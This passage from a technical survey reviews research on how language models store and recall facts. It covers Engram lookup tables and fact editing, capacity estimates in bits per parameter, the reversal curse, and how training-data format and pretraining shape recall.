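Different wordings use different sequences. "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" uses all three lengths, but a sentence that begins with "Angela Merkel" has only the two-token sequence available. The next table shows the share of the desired change that each entry receives under the paper's penalties for length, in its simplified version where the entries are added:

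| Wordings used for the edit | "Angela Merkel" | "of Angela Merkel" | "tongue of Angela Merkel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

If the edit uses only the first wording, the second receives 8 percent of the change and would probably still produce "German". Using both wordings raises that share to 72 percent, but the two-token entry is active in every sentence that names Merkel, including those about her birthplace. To cover more wordings, Cai and colleagues have the model write four paraphrases of each fact before editing.

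After 2,000 successive edits on CounterFact with EngramEdit, the model preferred the new answer for 99.5 percent of the edited prompts and 97.0 percent of rephrased ones. With MoEEdit, which changes the experts' MLP layers, the figures were 99.1 and 67.1 percent. On prompts about similar subjects, the score fell from 86.8 to 85.2 percent with EngramEdit and to 63.5 percent with MoEEdit.

The edits also carried over to questions that combine several facts, but mainly when the model wrote out its reasoning. It answered 36.9 percent of two-hop questions correctly with written reasoning, compared with 9.5 percent when it answered directly. Writing an intermediate name lets the model retrieve the edited entries for that name, much as it gave Ravfogel and colleagues' small models a new embedding to use. On four-hop questions, accuracy was only 15.1 percent even with written reasoning.

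Most of the remaining failures occur because facts are looked up by exact words. Only about 2 percent of the rephrased prompts contained none of the sequences edited for their fact, but these prompts accounted for half of the failures on rephrased prompts. Over 90 percent of the new errors on prompts about similar subjects occurred when the prompt contained an edited sequence, usually one edited for a different fact.

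The edits did more damage on ZsRE, whose unrelated questions come from another dataset. EngramEdit changed 5.3 percent of the answers to these questions from right to wrong, compared with 2.3 percent for MoEEdit. The model had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly before the edits, so with EngramEdit it lost about one in eight of its correct answers.

These results don't show that LongCat originally stored the facts in its table. Cai and colleagues left the original table unchanged and added each update as a separate vector whenever its exact sequence appeared. When they switched off the updates for a fact, the model usually preferred the old answer again. As with ROME, the edits show that the model can use an answer inserted at this point. The edits have not yet been tested on a model with Engram's gate.

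### How many of the facts the table holds

Switching the table off tests more directly what it holds. When Cheng and colleagues did this, the model kept 29 to 44 percent of its scores on factual benchmarks but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of knowledge.

Large released models now use such tables as well. According to DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model has 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion others. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar gated table, chosen because it adds capacity with almost no extra computation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set every row to zero in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next:

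| | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, normal | 52.4 | 39.6 |
| PopQA, table set to zero | 15.6 | 26.7 |
| Change on TriviaQA | −14.4 | −9.7 |
| Change on Natural Questions | −9.3 | −5.2 |

Without their tables, DeepSeek lost about 70 percent of its PopQA score and Qwen lost about a third. Qwen then answered more of the questions than DeepSeek, so the rest of Qwen seems to hold more of the facts that PopQA tests. Both models lost fewer points on the other two benchmarks than on PopQA, but the gap was much larger for DeepSeek. Qwen's loss on TriviaQA was still about three quarters of its loss on PopQA.

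DeepSeek's table seems to matter most for obscure subjects. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When Chen and colleagues compressed the table to about one bit per number, the model answered Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. Compression lowered the score by 6.2 points on the quarter of PopQA questions with the least popular subjects and by 1.5 points on the quarter with the most popular. Qwen's score also fell least on the most popular subjects, but it fell most on the second-least popular quarter.

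A model may also make little use of such a table. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on two models called Logos and Praxis, found that after training the average gate value never exceeded 0.0141 and that removing the table made almost no difference. One suggested reason is that the layers before the table already combined neighbouring tokens. The table in Logos was also comparatively tiny, at about 1.8 billion parameters.

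These tests probably overstate how many facts the tables hold, because a model trained with a table has never run without one. If the row for "Angela Merkel" mainly identifies her, and later MLP layers supply "German", setting the row to zero would remove the answer even though the fact was stored elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues' comparison at equal size also suggests that the tests overstate the number, since the model without Engram recalled almost as many facts.

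A linear probe could help tell the two cases apart. Each row of the table depends only on the words that select it, not on the rest of the prompt. If the probe could read hard-to-guess facts, such as a person's record label, from the rows of people it had not been trained on, the table itself would have to contain those facts.

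## How many facts fit in a model's parameters?

Engram's table has a known number of rows. An ordinary model has no such table, so researchers measure how much information it stores in total. This total might also help show whether the model stores facts in a learned space or in something like a lookup table, because a learned space might hold related facts in less room.

### Turning a birthday into bits

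Allen-Zhu and Li again invented people and gave them random attributes for *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), a later part of *Physics of Language Models*. A fact with $n$ equally likely answers contains $\log_2 n$ bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the answer. Each birthday is one of 67,200 dates (12 months × 28 days × 200 years), so it contains about 16 bits. Birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun bring the total to 47.6 bits per person. The city where someone works adds no bits, because the employer determines it.

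A model can also know part of a fact. If it gives the right answer a probability of $p$, it has stored

$$\log_2 n - \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits. A model that knows the month and day of a birthday but has to guess among 200 years gives the right date a probability of 1/200, so it has stored 16.0 − 7.6 = 8.4 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the words that state a fact, which means that predicting stock phrases earns nothing. They also count the names, since the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names belong to someone. For 100,000 people, the names add 10.6 bits each and bring the whole set to about 5.8 million bits. A model that learned all of this with 2.9 million parameters would store 2 bits per parameter.

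The weights must contain at least this much information, however the model arranges it.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained modernised versions of GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, in any wording, capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter in both deep and shallow models, and no model exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. In a single pass through the web, a model might see the capital of the United States a million times, but an obscure author's birthplace very few times.

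They then changed the design:

| Design | Capacity after 1,000 exposures | Capacity after 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | About 2 bits | About 1 bit |
| LLaMA and Mistral, with gated MLPs | About the same | Up to 1.3 times lower |
| GPT-2 with MLP layers a quarter of the size | About the same | About the same |
| GPT-2 without MLP layers | About the same | More than 1.5 times lower |
| GPT-2 with 32 experts per layer | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |

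Changing LLaMA's design back towards GPT-2 step by step showed that most of its disadvantage came from the gated MLPs, which are less stable and take longer to train. The mixture-of-experts model used only 8.8 percent of its parameters on each token, yet it stored facts in nearly all of them. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), which tests small released models after heavy compression, also suggests that knowledge depends on a model's total parameters rather than those it uses per token. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only two mixture-of-experts models.

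Quantizing the models by rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce their capacity, so they were storing facts at a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter, though Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one quantization method and applied it only after training.

Low-quality data did much more damage. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training text was junk describing 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn. With 100 exposures to the useful facts, the capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, it was lower by a factor of 1.3 than after 100 exposures without the junk. The model learned almost none of the junk, so the junk must have slowed the learning of the useful facts rather than filled up the model. Junk that described the same 1,000 people over and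 over did no harm. Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and a web address such as wikipedia.org might serve the same purpose in real data.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that these contain about 20 billion words, so the claim holds only if a word adds less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a public database of facts, in 100 passes. The two estimates cover different material and amounts of training, but the gap between them shows how uncertain it is to extrapolate from facts about invented people to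 real knowledge.

### Storing facts without MLP layers

Removing every MLP layer leaves a model with about a third of its parameters, not counting the embeddings. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, each remaining parameter stored as much as before, so the smaller model can store proportionally fewer facts.

This contradicts the claim that facts need MLP layers. It doesn't show how much the attention layers store in a model that also has MLP layers. The result after 100 exposures suggests that models learn facts faster with MLP layers, which could be enough to make those layers the main store for facts that are rare in the training data.

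*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can store a set of facts in either the value matrices of its attention heads or its MLP. Either is enough on its own if its number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the last layer from models that were nearly full and probed for the facts that remained. The models lost much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a safe with several combination locks, where one missing part can block access to everything. This fits the view that facts are distributed across layers, but as with patching, the missing layer may only have made facts stored in other layers readable. They considered the experiment too minor to report in detail.

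### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained the models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each string 704. As with the birthdays, the amount memorized was the data's total information minus the uncertainty that remained after training. They enlarged the dataset until this amount stopped rising, then divided it by the number of parameters.

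They describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate from quantization, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the predictions of unquantized models. The difference more likely comes from the data and the training:

- Every token in a random string counts towards the total. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English phrases, which use parameters but earn no bits.
- A string only has to continue itself from its own beginning, whereas a model trained on biographies has to connect each name to several attributes in changing order.
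- Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 strings. A dataset just large enough to fill their 6.9-million-parameter model would have given it more than 50,000 exposures to each string.

Varied wording probably doesn't explain the difference, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured slightly less capacity when each person had a single fixed biography. Longer training may explain it. In their experiments, training on each fact 1,000 times instead of 100 doubled capacity, although they doubt that training further would add much. Numerical precision explains little, since Morris and colleagues measured only 9 percent more capacity when they doubled the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits.

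Estimates of capacity vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same kind of measurement to small transformers trained to memorise random labels, and got about 0.8 bits per parameter, well below the 2 to 4 bits in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2.0 bits per adapter parameter. With the largest dataset, an adapter on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B scored zero because, after 16,000 steps, it had learned the general statistics of random tokens but had not yet memorised any one string well enough to count.

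These figures therefore depend on the model, the task and the training run. Comparisons within one set-up, such as those between designs, are more reliable than any single figure.

### The limit for one matrix

However a model is trained, its number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the information it stores. If each of $F$ facts has $F$ possible answers, the facts contain $F\log_2 F$ bits. The Hebbian MLPs that Garcia and colleagues built without training achieve this scaling. Packing facts tightly can make them harder to use, however. Graphcore Research's *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* describes an earlier construction in which the most compressed MLPs held many facts but gave outputs that a transformer could hardly use.

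For a linear associative memory, a single matrix that links keys to values, the exact limit is now known. Suppose there are $n$ keys and $n$ values, all random vectors with $d$ entries, and the right value has to score higher than every other value for every key. For large $n$, this is possible only if the matrix has at least

$$d^2 = 2\,n\ln n$$

entries. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved this. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, had independently predicted the same limit from a simplified version in which each key competes against its own set of wrong values.

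The formula follows from interference between stored facts. In an outer-product memory, the right value scores about 1, while wrong values get random scores with a typical size of $\sqrt{n}/d$. The largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times the typical size. Recall fails when this largest wrong score reaches 1, so setting it equal to 1 gives the formula.

A plain sum of outer products needs four times as many entries, $8n\ln n$, because the correct values' scores also vary and the memory fails if even one of them is too low. Barnfield and colleagues reach the better limit by reserving a small part of the matrix to repair the few facts that fail. In the best matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues studied, the correct values' scores all lie just above the highest competing score.

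Barnfield and colleagues also considered a memory that only has to rank the right value near the top, which could be enough if later layers refine the result. The table applies the formulas to vectors with 4,096 entries:

| Memory | Requirement | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain outer products | Right value first for every key | About 170,000 |
| Best possible matrix | Right value first for every key | About 630,000 |
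| Matrix trained for the weaker goal | Right value in the top 1 percent for almost every key | About 2.1 million |

With the weaker goal, over three times as many facts fit, but the top 1 percent of 2.1 million values still includes 21,000 candidates. Later layers would need much more information to choose among them.

Matrices of this size can hold somewhat more than the main formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that fits their simulations well and would raise the estimate from 630,000 to about 860,000, or roughly 1 bit per parameter. This ratio falls towards 0.72 as $n$ grows. Transformers can store more per parameter because they also train their embeddings and have nonlinear layers. However, real keys and values are harder to store than random ones because many of them overlap.

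### Can capacity tell a lookup table from a geometry?

By the description lengths that Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimated, a geometry is shorter than a lookup table when

$$\frac{|E|}{|V|} > \frac{m\log_2\Delta}{\log_2|V|}$$

where $|E|/|V|$ is the number of links per entity, and each entity has $m$ coordinates with $\Delta$ possible positions. Suppose that 10,000 people each get 20 coordinates with 16 possible positions. The geometry uses 80 bits per person and the table about 13 bits per link, so the geometry becomes shorter from the seventh link per person.

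The path-star graph has only one link per node. With 10,000 paths of six nodes, a table that stores each link in one direction needs about 780,000 bits. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate that the geometry could work with about $\log_2 10{,}000$ dimensions, which still comes to about 1.7 million bits. They also compared how large the weights have to be and found no clear advantage for either form in such graphs, but the models still formed a geometry.

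More links give the geometry an advantage only if the same coordinates can still reproduce them all. This may be possible when the links follow a pattern, as when people from the same country share a language. If every link is random, each one adds information that must be stored however the coordinates are arranged, so the geometry needs more coordinates or more precise ones. This is why the embedding table in Ravfogel and colleagues' theorem has to grow with the number of facts.

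The experiments behind the 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures used random facts and random strings, which have no structure that a learned space could compress. A model could reach either figure with a lookup table, a learned space or a mixture of the two.

Capacity may matter more for real text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, performance on new text began to improve only once the dataset contained more information than the model could store. They suggest that a model that has reached its capacity has to share information between examples, and so learns general patterns. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, while the training data for one such model took up about 7,000 gigabytes. Large language models are therefore under pressure to compress their training data, a pressure that Noroozizadeh and colleagues had ruled out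 in their small graphs.

One could test this by inventing people whose attributes depend on one another to a known degree, for example by making nationality predict mother tongue in 90 percent of cases. If a model of fixed size could store more people as the dependence increased, it would be saving room by sharing information. One would still have to examine the vectors to show that it did so geometrically, because a lookup table could also save room by storing a default language for each country and a list of exceptions.

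## How training decides whether a stored fact can be recalled

A model can recite some facts that it cannot use, and these still take up part of its capacity, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate at about 2 bits per parameter. Whether the model can use a fact depends heavily on how the training text presents it. In their biography experiments, small transformers of the same design memorised the same kind of facts equally well, but the share of test questions they answered correctly ranged from about 4 percent to nearly all.

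### One biography or five

In the basic version of the data, each invented person had one biography, with six sentences always in the same order: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the model on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. In other versions of the data, they varied the wording of the biographies, the order of the sentences, or both.

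| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with different wording | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

A larger model and more repetition didn't make up for the lack of variety. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after reading each person's single biography 1,350 times. Even the 9.7 percent overstates how much the model could recall. It got 33 percent of the birth dates right, probably because they always came straight after the name, and always answering "New York" gets the employer's city right about 14 percent of the time.

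### Facts linked to the name

Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on the model's last layer to see what the extra biographies had changed. As the model processed a biography, the probe predicted an attribute, such as the employer, at several points in the text. With one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. With five fully varied biographies per person, it was almost always right from the first point tested, which came after the person's name but before any of the attributes.

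The model can predict that Anya Briar Forger works at Meta Platforms in two ways. It can link the employer to her name alone, or to everything in the biography so far, including that she was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton and studied communications at MIT. If the text never varies, both links predict the employer equally well. But a question contains only her name, so the second link is useless for answering it. In terms of an associative memory, the model has stored the right value under a key that no question produces. Shuffling the sentences discourages the second link, because the name is then the only clue that always comes before the employer.

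Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a probe on inputs containing only a name. Across versions of the data, the probe's accuracy closely matched the share of questions the fine-tuned model could answer. When the attributes could not be read from the name, no fine-tuning method they tried fixed the model's poor recall.

A model can learn to answer questions about people who have only one biography each if its training data includes several biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect. The model evidently learned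 from the celebrities' biographies to link this type of fact to names, then did the same for everyone else. Models may therefore find it easier to use an obscure politician's biography because the web contains many articles about famous politicians such as Angela Merkel.

### Mixing questions into the training

Another remedy is to train on biographies and questions together. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. The model first learned facts from the questions, then memorised the biographies of the same people, and only later learned the remaining biographies and how to answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies past exam papers before the textbook.

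In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) investigated why mixing helps by fine-tuning three pretrained models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people. In a shorter version of the paper, they report that Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.7 percent of the test questions after mixed training but only 35.9 percent when the questions came in a separate second stage. Both versions of the model recited at least 97 percent of the biographical facts. The two-stage model's accuracy fell from 78.9 percent for the birth date, the first fact in each biography, to 16.4 percent for the employer, the fifth. After mixed training, accuracy fell less, from 89.0 to 64.8 percent.

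Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between mixed and two-stage training through gradients, which determine how training adjusts a vector. In mixed training, the gradients from a biography and from a question about the same fact pointed in similar directions. The model learned to build similar vectors for both texts from the person's name and the relation, which the texts share. In two-stage training, the gradients did not point in similar directions. The model had already learned to use the entire preceding biography, and the later questions led it to build a different vector. By their measure, the vectors for a person's job were similar enough for recall in 76 percent of cases after mixed training and 20 percent after two-stage training.

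That measure makes the threshold between successful and failed recall look clearer than it is. The researchers compared the two vectors only along certain directions, which they chose partly so that the vectors would differ strongly when recall failed and little when it succeeded.

A simpler test by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a probe to read a person's job from the model's vectors for questions, then applied it to biographies. In the two-stage model, the probe did much better on full biographies than on questions. When they cut each biography down to the name and the sentence about the job, the gap shrank to less than ten points. Removing the earlier sentences therefore reduced the probe's performance more than switching from a statement to a question did, as Allen-Zhu and Li's probes would suggest.

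### The reversal curse

Varied wording doesn't help a model recall a fact when the question reverses the order used in training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all with the name and the description in the same order.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
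|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. The training data also included other facts stated in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements are reversible, but this didn't help. GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so the problem isn't the model's grasp of logic.

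The test is fair only if the fact implies the answer to the reversed question. For example, "Merkel is a physicist" doesn't imply that the answer to "Which physicist?" is Merkel. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines success as predicting the subject from the original answer under the correct inverse relation, such as "wife of" for "husband of".

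The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained from scratch could almost never identify a person from their attributes, even when the question listed all of them and asked only for the first name. Varied biographies and mixed training did not help. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before the name. Order can also matter within a single answer. Some models that correctly gave a full birth date, such as "October 2, 1996", failed when asked for the year alone, because the month and day had always come first in training.

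Next-token training explains much of this. The sentence "Angela Merkel's husband is Joachim Sauer" trains a model to predict Sauer from Merkel, and nothing in it requires the model to predict Merkel from Sauer. An outer-product memory has the same limitation. Let $k$ be the key for Merkel and $v$ the value for Sauer, with $W = v k^\top$. Then

$$Wk = v\,(k\cdot k), \qquad Wv = v\,(k\cdot v)$$

The product $Wk$ returns Sauer. If $k$ and $v$ are nearly orthogonal, $Wv$ is close to zero, so the memory returns almost nothing when given Sauer. Getting from Sauer back to Merkel would require a separate entry, $k v^\top$.

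In a geometric memory, by contrast, the score $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$ is the same in both directions, so a model that stored facts purely this way should have no reversal curse. The curse is therefore decent evidence for the lookup view, at least for facts a model has recently learned from text in one direction. The curse doesn't rule out a geometry, because a model can use different vectors for reading a name and for writing it. The path-star models formed a geometry but still needed reversed edges to write out paths in large graphs.

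### Training in both directions

If next-token prediction causes the problem, a different training objective should reduce it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. On a reversal task, GLM was right about 80 percent of the time, while Llama was never right. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-token prediction but trained on every text twice, once in its normal order and once with the word order reversed and names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks, even compared with standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

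In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that such methods all make the model practise predicting the name it will later have to recall. They trained models to restore masked words, then tested them on reversed questions about invented celebrities. BERT-Large, which can attend in both directions, answered 86.4 percent correctly. Gemma 3 4B reached 45.0 percent when each training text followed a masked copy of itself. When the researchers never masked the celebrity's name, neither model had to predict it and both scores fell to zero, so being able to see the text on both sides wasn't enough.

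In the biography experiments, models with BERT-style training often failed even on ordinary questions when the answer was several words long. When a model has to restore "Bellevue" in "Bellevue, WA" during training, it can use "WA" as a clue instead of the person's name.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also asked whether a model that can answer in both directions stores one fact or two. They compared the model's internal vectors just before the answer and found that the vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In the Gemma set-up, a linear probe couldn't classify whether the step from a fact led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They interpret these results as evidence that the model stores two separate entries. The evidence is weak because the model is about to write "Sauer" in one case and "Merkel" in the other, so the vectors should differ at that point even if both answers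 come from the same stored link. The probe also tested only for linear relationships.

### Reversal in later models

Berglund and colleagues found the reversal curse in GPT-4. When they asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it answered correctly 79 percent of the time. When they gave it the parent from each of the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs and asked for the child, it named the celebrity in only 33 percent of cases, even though one correct answer in ten tries was enough. They suspect that the web mostly mentions the celebrity before the parent, but they can't inspect GPT-4's training data to check.

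The gap is much smaller in newer models. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 did nine points worse on reversed questions, but only two points worse when it could reason before answering. Reasoning lets the model write down candidate names and check them in the forward direction.

In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a multiple-choice question supplies the missing name. If one of the options is "Angela Merkel", the model can recall her husband's name and check whether it matches the question, so it could answer correctly with a link in only one direction.

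### The form of the question

A small change in a prompt can also decide whether a model recalls a fact. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two kinds of learning with two copies of Pythia-410M, a small pretrained model:

1. Both copies learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy saw only statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw each fact in five forms, including a question, a short dialogue and "Capital of A: B."
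2. Both copies then learned the capitals of 1,000 different countries, and this time both saw only statements.

The table shows how often each copy completed a prompt about the second group of countries correctly:

| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
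| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Since the second stage was identical, the difference must come from the first. The copy trained on statements had learned the facts just as well, but it couldn't produce them after a colon, and its score on the list form stayed at zero even after training four times as long on the second group.

The first stage helped mostly by teaching the model a way of responding to a prompt. When all the capitals in the first stage were wrong, accuracy on "The capital of X:" and "- Capital of X:" still averaged 68 percent, compared with 1 percent after training on statements alone. When the first stage was about currencies, accuracy averaged 94 percent.

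The skill was also fairly superficial. Accuracy stayed low on the prompt "X's capital is", which shares no pair of neighbouring tokens with the forms in the first stage. For the copy trained on statements, success across 16 prompts rose with the number of final words that matched the training sentence, from 2 percent with one word to 97 percent with four.

### Changing the vector before the answer

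Jang and colleagues then used activation patching on the copy trained on statements. Inserting the vector from the last position of "The capital of X is" at the last position of "- Capital of X:" raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3 percent. Patching in the opposite direction lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. Replacing the vector at the country's name instead made no difference.

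A vector from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1 percent, so the inserted vector did not need to contain the answer. Together, these results suggest that the country's position already held the necessary information and that the last position failed to extract it. In the usual account of recall, this would be a failure in the extraction step rather than in loading attributes at the subject.

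But at the layer they used, much of the effect came from the last word. Inserting a vector from a prompt that named no country raised accuracy to 73.4 percent, and rewriting the prompt to end in "is" raised it to 94.8 percent without any patching. Two layers later, a vector from a prompt without a country recovered only 2 percent, while vectors from prompts with a country still recovered 70 to 78 percent, so the effect there depended on more than the word "is".

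In the last experiment, the researchers shifted the vector before each answer while a model learned the second group of capitals from ordinary statements. They shifted it towards the vector that another form of prompt would produce, then removed the shift after training. Pythia-410M now completed "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3 percent of the time, up from 2.4 percent, although they had not used this form to calculate the shift. A random shift raised accuracy only to 10.0 percent.

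In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a random shift raised accuracy from 48.2 to 72.2 percent, and the targeted shift raised it to 99.3 percent. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning to produce the answer from a wider range of vectors, whatever the direction of the shift.

Models with broader training seem less sensitive to wording. Qwen completed the list form correctly 60.3 percent of the time after the same treatment that left Pythia at zero. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the Wikipedia text with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of their 13 models. The colon problem is therefore more relevant when someone fine-tunes a small model on a company's internal documents than when someone asks a leading commercial model about Merkel.

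### Recognising an answer before producing it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared two ways of testing the same fact. They fine-tuned eight open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, each stated in ten paraphrases. During training, they regularly asked the models to supply an answer, such as the cure for an invented disease, and to judge whether a proposed answer was correct.

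All eight models learned to recognise correct answers before they could produce them. In some cases, a model judged answers correctly at a rate well above chance while its own answers were nearly always wrong. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old answers collapsed. Their ability to recognise those answers declined more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in the larger models.

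A model may recognize a fact early in training after storing only part of it, because judging an answer takes less information than producing one. Suppose a model has learned only the month of an invented person's birthday. It can accept the right date every time and reject 11 out of 12 random wrong ones, for an average accuracy of 96 percent. But to produce the full date, it must guess among 28 days and 200 years, and will be right once in 5,600 tries. So a model that recognizes a fact but can't produce it may have stored only part of the fact, or may have stored all of it but be unable to recall it. The collapse during later training is better evidence of a recall problem, because the models had been able to produce those answers before, though they could also have lost part of each fact.

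To update a fact, Davidson and colleagues also replaced the old answer with a new one in all the training sentences. The models soon produced only the new answer, but when asked to judge, they accepted both answers as correct. The training sentences had not included any statement that the old answer was wrong. Most updates in ordinary text also lack such a statement. For example, an article about a new chancellor seldom includes the fact that the previous one no longer holds the office. Testing only whether a model produces the new answer would therefore miss that it still accepts the old one.

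Davidson and colleagues found a similar sequence in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which they tested on stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little coverage, the models could neither produce nor recognise the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with the most they could also produce it. The researchers had to estimate coverage from the topic and the year, because the companies don't publish their training data.

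### How the parts used for recall change

The components a model uses to recall facts also change during pretraining. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (*Time Course MechInterp*, 2025) examined 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B from the first third of its training, and the finished model. For 160 facts, they traced each predicted token backwards through the model to find the attention heads and MLP layers that contributed more than a set amount. They called a head general if it contributed across whole sentences, and specialised if it contributed only to the answers for one relation or one fact.

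| Attention heads, out of 1,024 | First snapshot | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to the answers of a relation | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to the answer of a fact | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The model relied mostly on general heads at first and added specialised ones later. It also learned places sooner than people. Accuracy reached 80 percent after 104 billion tokens for relations such as a country's capital, but only after 293 billion for relations such as a book's author. Shortly before that point, the right name was usually already among the model's ten most probable answers, so the model mainly had to learn to rank it first.

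The heads for individual facts changed the most. Of all the heads that had this role in either the last snapshot or the finished model, only about 20 percent had it in both. More than two thirds of the training took place between the two, so the turnover was not necessarily rapid. A head near the cut-off can also gain or lose its role through a very small change. MLP layers kept their roles more consistently. This would make sense if MLP layers store the facts and attention heads learn better ways to extract them, but the tracing can't confirm this because it shows only which components contribute to an answer.

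### Missing facts and missing access

A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a fact. The model may instead have linked the fact to the wrong cues, learned it only in the other direction, or never learned to respond to that form of prompt.

Language models can fail to recall obscure facts that they have stored, although researchers have usually explained such failures by a lack of storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-read and most-read fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. By their measure, Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the obscure facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. It could directly recall 63.3 percent of the stored obscure facts and 84.6 percent of the stored popular ones. In models built for reasoning, thinking before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly,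 and at most 20 percent of the facts that they didn't seem to have stored. None of the questions required several steps of inference, so the reasoning probably helped the models find what they had already stored.

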